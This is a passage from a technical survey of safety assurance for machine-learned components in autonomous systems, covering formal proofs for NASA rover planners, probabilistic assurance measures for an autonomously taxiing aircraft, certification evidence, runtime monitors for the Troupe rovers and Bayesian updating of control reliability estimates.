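These examples show that engineers can prove some properties of a neural network even if they cannot fully specify its task. For instance, they might prove that a steering command stays within a limit for a defined range of inputs. Such a proof may be valuable, but it does not show that the network recognises the runway in every image. The safety case has to state the narrower property and explain how much it contributes to the aircraft's safety.

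The rover's collision requirement, R2, shows how a proof can help with the rest of the system. Kind2 could not prove R2 partly because CoCoSim had no model of Vision, the component that detects obstacles. The paper does not say how Vision works, but detecting obstacles is a typical task for a learned component. The researchers used Event-B to prove a more limited property of the planner:

∀p, x · p ∈ PlanSet ∧ x ∈ p ⇒ x ∉ Obs

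In words, if p is one of the planner's paths and x is a cell on p, then x is not in Obs, the set of cells with obstacles. The rover's planner gets its information about obstacles from Vision. If Vision misses a box, the box is not in the planner's set, and the rover can drive into it without contradicting the proof.

The proof still narrows the argument against collisions. If the planner never chooses a path through a reported obstacle, what remains is to show that Vision reports the obstacles, that the rover's position is correctly determined and that the rover follows the path. Developers of a learned Vision component can therefore see that the rest of the rover relies on it to report obstacles. They would probably have to support that claim with tests and an estimated error rate, since no realistic detector finds every obstacle. FRET did not yet support probabilistic requirements, which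 Bourbouh and colleagues list as future work.

Engineers can also keep some safety properties independent of the learned component. The proof of R1 does not use Vision's contract, so it would remain valid if a neural network replaced Vision. But a rover stuck against an unseen obstacle might use more power than the model assumes, so the engineers would still have to justify the assumptions about battery use.

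Some assumptions need checking on the physical machine. Bourbouh and colleagues could not prove that the rover's estimated position matched its actual position, although everything else depended on it. They recommend physical testing, and suggest using such formal requirements to generate monitors that check whether the requirements hold while the rover operates.

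## Learned components and assurance during operation, 2024 to 2026

A safety case for a learned component depends on facts that can change after approval, such as the weather or the component's error rate. In 2024 Šljivo and five colleagues published a framework for checking some of these facts while a system runs. It produces what they call a dynamic assurance case, which combines fixed parts with parts re-evaluated from operational data, much like Šljivo's earlier proposal for vehicle platoons. At a 2023 meeting of the Software Certification Consortium, Denney distinguished updates during a mission from updates between missions. Written arguments suit updates between missions because people have to read them, but during a mission the system itself may have to react, which requires numbers.

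### Confidence in a taxiing aircraft

In 2019 and 2020, Erfan Asaadi, Denney and Pai, working without Šljivo, had worked out how to produce such numbers for a learned component. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. A camera on the wing films the runway, and a neural network with about 100 layers estimates how far the nose wheel is from the centreline and how far the aircraft's heading is off course. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

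Asaadi, Denney and Pai used the term "assurance measure" for the probability that a component or system has a stated property. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019), they began with the accuracy of the network alone. They trained it on a simulated airport at noon in clear weather, then built a statistical model to predict its error on each new image, with a margin of uncertainty. In clear and overcast noon conditions, 91 per cent of the actual errors fell within two standard deviations of the prediction, close to the 95 per cent expected of a good model. The uncertainty grew noticeably in fog and at 6 pm, so it could serve as a warning that the images no longer resemble the training data. But the uncertainty was also large for roughly the first 350 images of one clear-noon run, and some errors fell outside even this wider margin.

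An aircraft can stray from the centreline even if its network is accurate, so Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, moved to a property of the whole system. The aircraft should stay within 2 metres of the centreline, and the assurance measure is

Pr(|d| < 2 m)

where d is the actual distance. Nobody knows d during taxiing. A second probability model therefore estimates it from the current image, the network's outputs, the aircraft's previous position and a detector for unusual images. It also forecasts d over the next two seconds.

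In one simulated run, the model estimated a probability of about 95 per cent that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the centreline. The claim of safe taxiing fails once the estimated probability that the aircraft is outside this limit reaches 30 per cent, and the aircraft can then slow down or stop. An aircraft 2 metres off the centreline is still on the runway, so the threshold can be much higher than aviation targets of one in a million. The researchers and their industrial partners chose 30 per cent by judgement, because a stricter threshold would stop the aircraft too often.

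The most striking result came from a simulated overcast day at 12:15 pm. When the aircraft was more than 2 metres off, one version of the network detected this only 1 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the probability model. However, the probability model also raised a false alarm in 20 per cent of the situations where the aircraft was within the limit. This is good evidence that an assurance measure can add something to a network's own output, but all the tests were run in a simulator, and the probability model was trained on about 37,000 of the simulator's images. A reviewer would want an argument for that model too, and Asaadi and colleagues left the reliability of its software to later work.

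### How good does the network have to be?

A learned component that is monitored during operation still needs evidence from development. In a May 2024 milestone report for NASA's System-Wide Safety project, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, 14 researchers at Ames set out the evidence they consider necessary (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024). Pai and three of Šljivo's co-authors on the 2024 framework contributed, but Šljivo did not. The report mainly covers neural networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. The right-hand column below applies its categories to the taxiing network as an illustration.

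| Evidence about | For the taxiing network, for example |
|---|---|
| Requirements, intended use and environment | The 2-metre limit, and the runways, weather and times of day |
| Model design and choice of algorithm | Why the task needs 100 layers |
| Performance | Error during training, after training and after conversion for the aircraft's computer |
| Implementation | How engineers converted the trained network |
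| Integration | How the network behaves with the real camera and controller |
| Verification and validation of all the above | Whether the test images include low sun and worn markings |

Agogino and colleagues wrote the report to inform the FAA and the aviation industry, and they did not specify how much of this evidence would be enough. A year later, in *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, Morris and Brat (2025) still thought it unclear whether AI-enabled systems have a path to certification.

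According to the report, a network's usual performance figures are hard to relate to safety targets. A developer may know that a network finds 95 per cent of the signs in a test set without knowing whether that is safe. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) calculates the required figure for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A network examines 12 successive images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

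Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in a single image. The system fails if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12:

P(failure) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the result is about 0.5 in 10,000, well within the limit. The system reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. With the safety margin Pai chose, testing requires at least 26,393 independent samples that represent real operation.

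This gives the developers of a perception network a requirement they can test, even though nobody can write down what a sign looks like in every image. The formula assumes that misses in successive images are independent, an assumption Pai defends in the paper. Suppose that glare hides the sign in all 12 images in one taxi operation out of 1,000. The miss rate per image rises by only about 0.001, so the network still passes its test. But the system now misses at least one sign in 1,000 operations, five times the limit. A reviewer should therefore ask how often the network fails over a whole approach to a sign, as well as on single images.

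Pai's example also has a fairly lenient target, because the pilot remains the main safeguard and the safety analysis rates a failed alert as minor. A function whose failure could destroy the aircraft would have a much stricter target.

### Monitoring the Troupe rovers

Šljivo developed the 2024 framework with Anastasia Mavridou, Johann Schumann, Ivan Perez, Pavlo Vlastos and Corey Carter. They applied it to Troupe, an Ames project to build a fleet of rovers that map unknown terrain together. Each rover runs several small programs that exchange messages. One, LOCIO, determines the rover's position, which others use to navigate and to build the map from camera images.

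The worked example is the hazard that a rover has the wrong idea of its own position. It could then hit an obstacle, or stay stuck while it waits for a better position. The position sensor is noisy, so the rover smooths its readings with a Kalman filter, the kind of algorithm that also estimated fuel in the Scania example. Very large errors can make the filter diverge, which means that its estimate drifts away from the true position. Šljivo and colleagues had observed two kinds of large error, and gave each its own control:

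- Some readings are obviously wrong because they lie outside fixed bounds. A simple threshold catches these.
- Others are possible positions that the rover could not have reached, given its speed, heading and pattern of movement. Catching these takes a more elaborate check.

They first estimated that each control would catch 99 per cent of large errors. The paper gives no test data for this estimate, but the remaining risk in the bow-tie diagram depends on it, so it is natural to check the estimate during operation. The framework does this in four steps.

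Engineers choose the measures by finding the events and controls in the safety architecture that most affect the remaining risk. For the rover, the measures include how often it detected a position error, how often a wrong position degraded its performance, and the recent trend in the error. These are simpler than the probabilities in the taxiing work.

Engineers then write requirements in FRET for how the controls must behave. One requirement concerns the quality score that comes with each position. If the score is "critical", it must return to "low", the next level up, within one second. As with the inspection rover, the exact wording matters, because if "low" excludes "good", a score that jumped straight from "critical" to "good" and stayed there would violate the requirement.

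Bourbouh and colleagues had suggested runtime monitors for the inspection rover, and two sets of tools now generate them from the requirements. Ogma uses the Copilot language to produce C code that runs in predictable time and a fixed amount of memory. Copilot can also supply a formal proof that the code matches its specification. R2U2 runs once a second as a separate program and reads the messages the other programs exchange, so it requires no changes to the rover's own software.

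**Displaying the results.** The rover sends the monitors' results to the ground control system, where operators can watch them live.

The researchers tried this with one rover. They left it still on a table for a minute, moved it around there for 30 seconds, then twice took it off the table and put it back. The Copilot monitor counted violations of the rule against impossible position changes, and these coincided with implausible estimates of position and speed. R2U2 reported when the rover was moving, when it exceeded a speed threshold and when it was on the table. The quality score sometimes dropped below its best range while the rover was moving, but violated its requirement only during start-up.

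The test shows that the chain from a written requirement to a live display works. It provides little evidence for the 99 per cent, because the researchers did not report how many large errors the controls missed. A monitor can count only the errors it catches, so counting the rest requires another source. In this test R2U2 calculated the rover's speed from the same position signal it was checking, so a smooth but wrong signal could have passed. Wheel speed or an external tracking system would provide a more independent check.

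### Updating the 99 per cent

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe how to revise such an estimate. Their example is again the taxiing aircraft, where one control switches off the learned perception if it goes wrong. In their hypothetical figures, the control worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated integrity is 75 per cent. It then works in six of ten taxi operations, and pooling the results lowers the estimate to 30/42, or about 71 per cent. Pooling the results this way is a form of Bayesian updating, and it assumes that the tests resemble real operation.

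The same method works for the rover, shown here with invented figures rather than data from the Troupe project. Suppose an external tracking system records 50 impossible position changes, three of which the control missed. If the control caught 99 per cent of such changes, it would miss three or more out of 50 only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so the 99 per cent estimate was probably too high. How far to lower it depends on the evidence behind the original estimate. Suppose also that each kind of large error occurs 100 times in 1,000 hours of driving, and that the threshold control still catches 99 per cent of the kind it is meant to catch.

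| Evidence behind the original 99% | Revised estimate for the control | Large errors reaching the filter per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new data | 99% | 2.0 |
| 100 tests with 1 miss | 146/150 = 97.3% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 tests with 10 misses | 1,037/1,050 = 98.8% | 2.2 |

Three misses nearly double the estimated number of errors that reach the filter if the original estimate is based on only 100 tests, but raise it by about an eighth if it is based on 1,000. An engineer who enters "99 per cent" in a safety architecture should therefore also record where the number came from. Multiplying the two miss rates to conclude that only one error in 10,000 gets through would also be wrong, because the controls deal with different errors and do not back each other up.

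In the taxiing example, Denney and Pai use the revised figures to recalculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. They also count the four failures as four more occasions on which the runway markings were hard to see. The probability rises by 49 per cent, from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but stays in the same risk category. If the operator also lets the aircraft stray further before emergency braking starts, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000 and no longer meets the safety target, possibly before the aircraft has had any accident. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin practical drift. Detecting this drift early is probably the best reason to keep the numbers up to date.

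Operational data is much less useful for showing that accidents are very rare. Denney and Pai use a target of one runway overrun per million taxi operations. Showing directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system meets this target would take about three million operations without an overrun. Denney and Pai acknowledge this problem and suggest that comparing the current risk with the approved risk partly avoids it.

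### Progress since the rover test

Šljivo and colleagues left two gaps. Their example hazard involves a noisy sensor and a filter, neither of which is a machine-learned component. The ground station's screens displayed the measures, but the team had not yet fed them back into AdvoCATE and planned to do so in future work.

Denney and Pai have partly closed the second gap. They report a preliminary version of AdvoCATE that imports live data from simulations or sensors, recalculates the measures and marks any that miss their thresholds in red. Each measure links to the claims and controls that depend on it. The prototype passes on only average values, so a 99 per cent result from 100 tests looks the same as one from 1,000. In *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, Brat (2025) lists Šljivo with Denney and Pai as the researchers extending AdvoCATE to safety cases in operation, but gives no new results.

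The first gap seems to remain. In *AI/ML Assurance*, project slides from February 2024, Brat, Ellis and Brandt mention NASA rover studies that use machine learning for vision but do not describe them. The latest entry in an online list of Šljivo's publications is a 2024 conference paper on the rover swarm, and a search found no paper or talk by Šljivo from 2025 or 2026. Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, who worked with Šljivo on the inspection rover, have since proposed a similar idea with other colleagues, but *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) works out only the design-time phase.

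Engineers could apply much of the rover method directly to a learned component. A monitor could reject an estimate from the taxiing network if the aircraft could not have moved that far since the last image. It would not detect a constant error of 3 metres, because each estimate would be consistent with the one before. Some outputs also have no physical limit to check against. A planner can test whether a reported position is possible, but if a camera reports no obstacle, the monitor needs another way to check for one.

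### Other ways to make the argument

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, starts much earlier. Engineers build the argument along the stages of development, from the safety requirements through the data and training to verification and deployment. Under AMLAS, they would have to justify the choice of training images for the taxiing network, which the rover framework doesn't address. A monitor may reveal that a network performs badly at dusk, but it is better to find out before deployment that the training set contains no images taken at dusk.

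The weakness of an argument from development is that it depends on predicting where and how people will use the system. AMLAS includes guidance to consider monitoring after deployment, and Šljivo's framework offers a concrete way to do it. Evidence from training and testing can justify the first estimate of a component's reliability, and the monitors can then show whether that estimate remains accurate in operation.

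Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby are more sceptical about relying on the learned component. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, they start from the principle that engineers should understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They prefer to surround the learned component with simpler, conventionally built safeguards, so that safety depends on it as little as possible. A bow-tie diagram suits this approach because it shows which controls would still work if the network failed.

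They also recognise its main difficulty, that a safeguard often has to perceive the world too. If a rover's emergency stop uses the same camera and network as its planner, both can miss the same box. A bumper switch or a laser rangefinder would be a better safeguard because it can fail for different reasons. For a function that could kill someone, independent safeguards seem the sounder starting point, since even a perfect record of a network's misses doesn't prevent the next one. Šljivo's monitors would then be most useful for checking that these safeguards work as often as assumed in the safety case.
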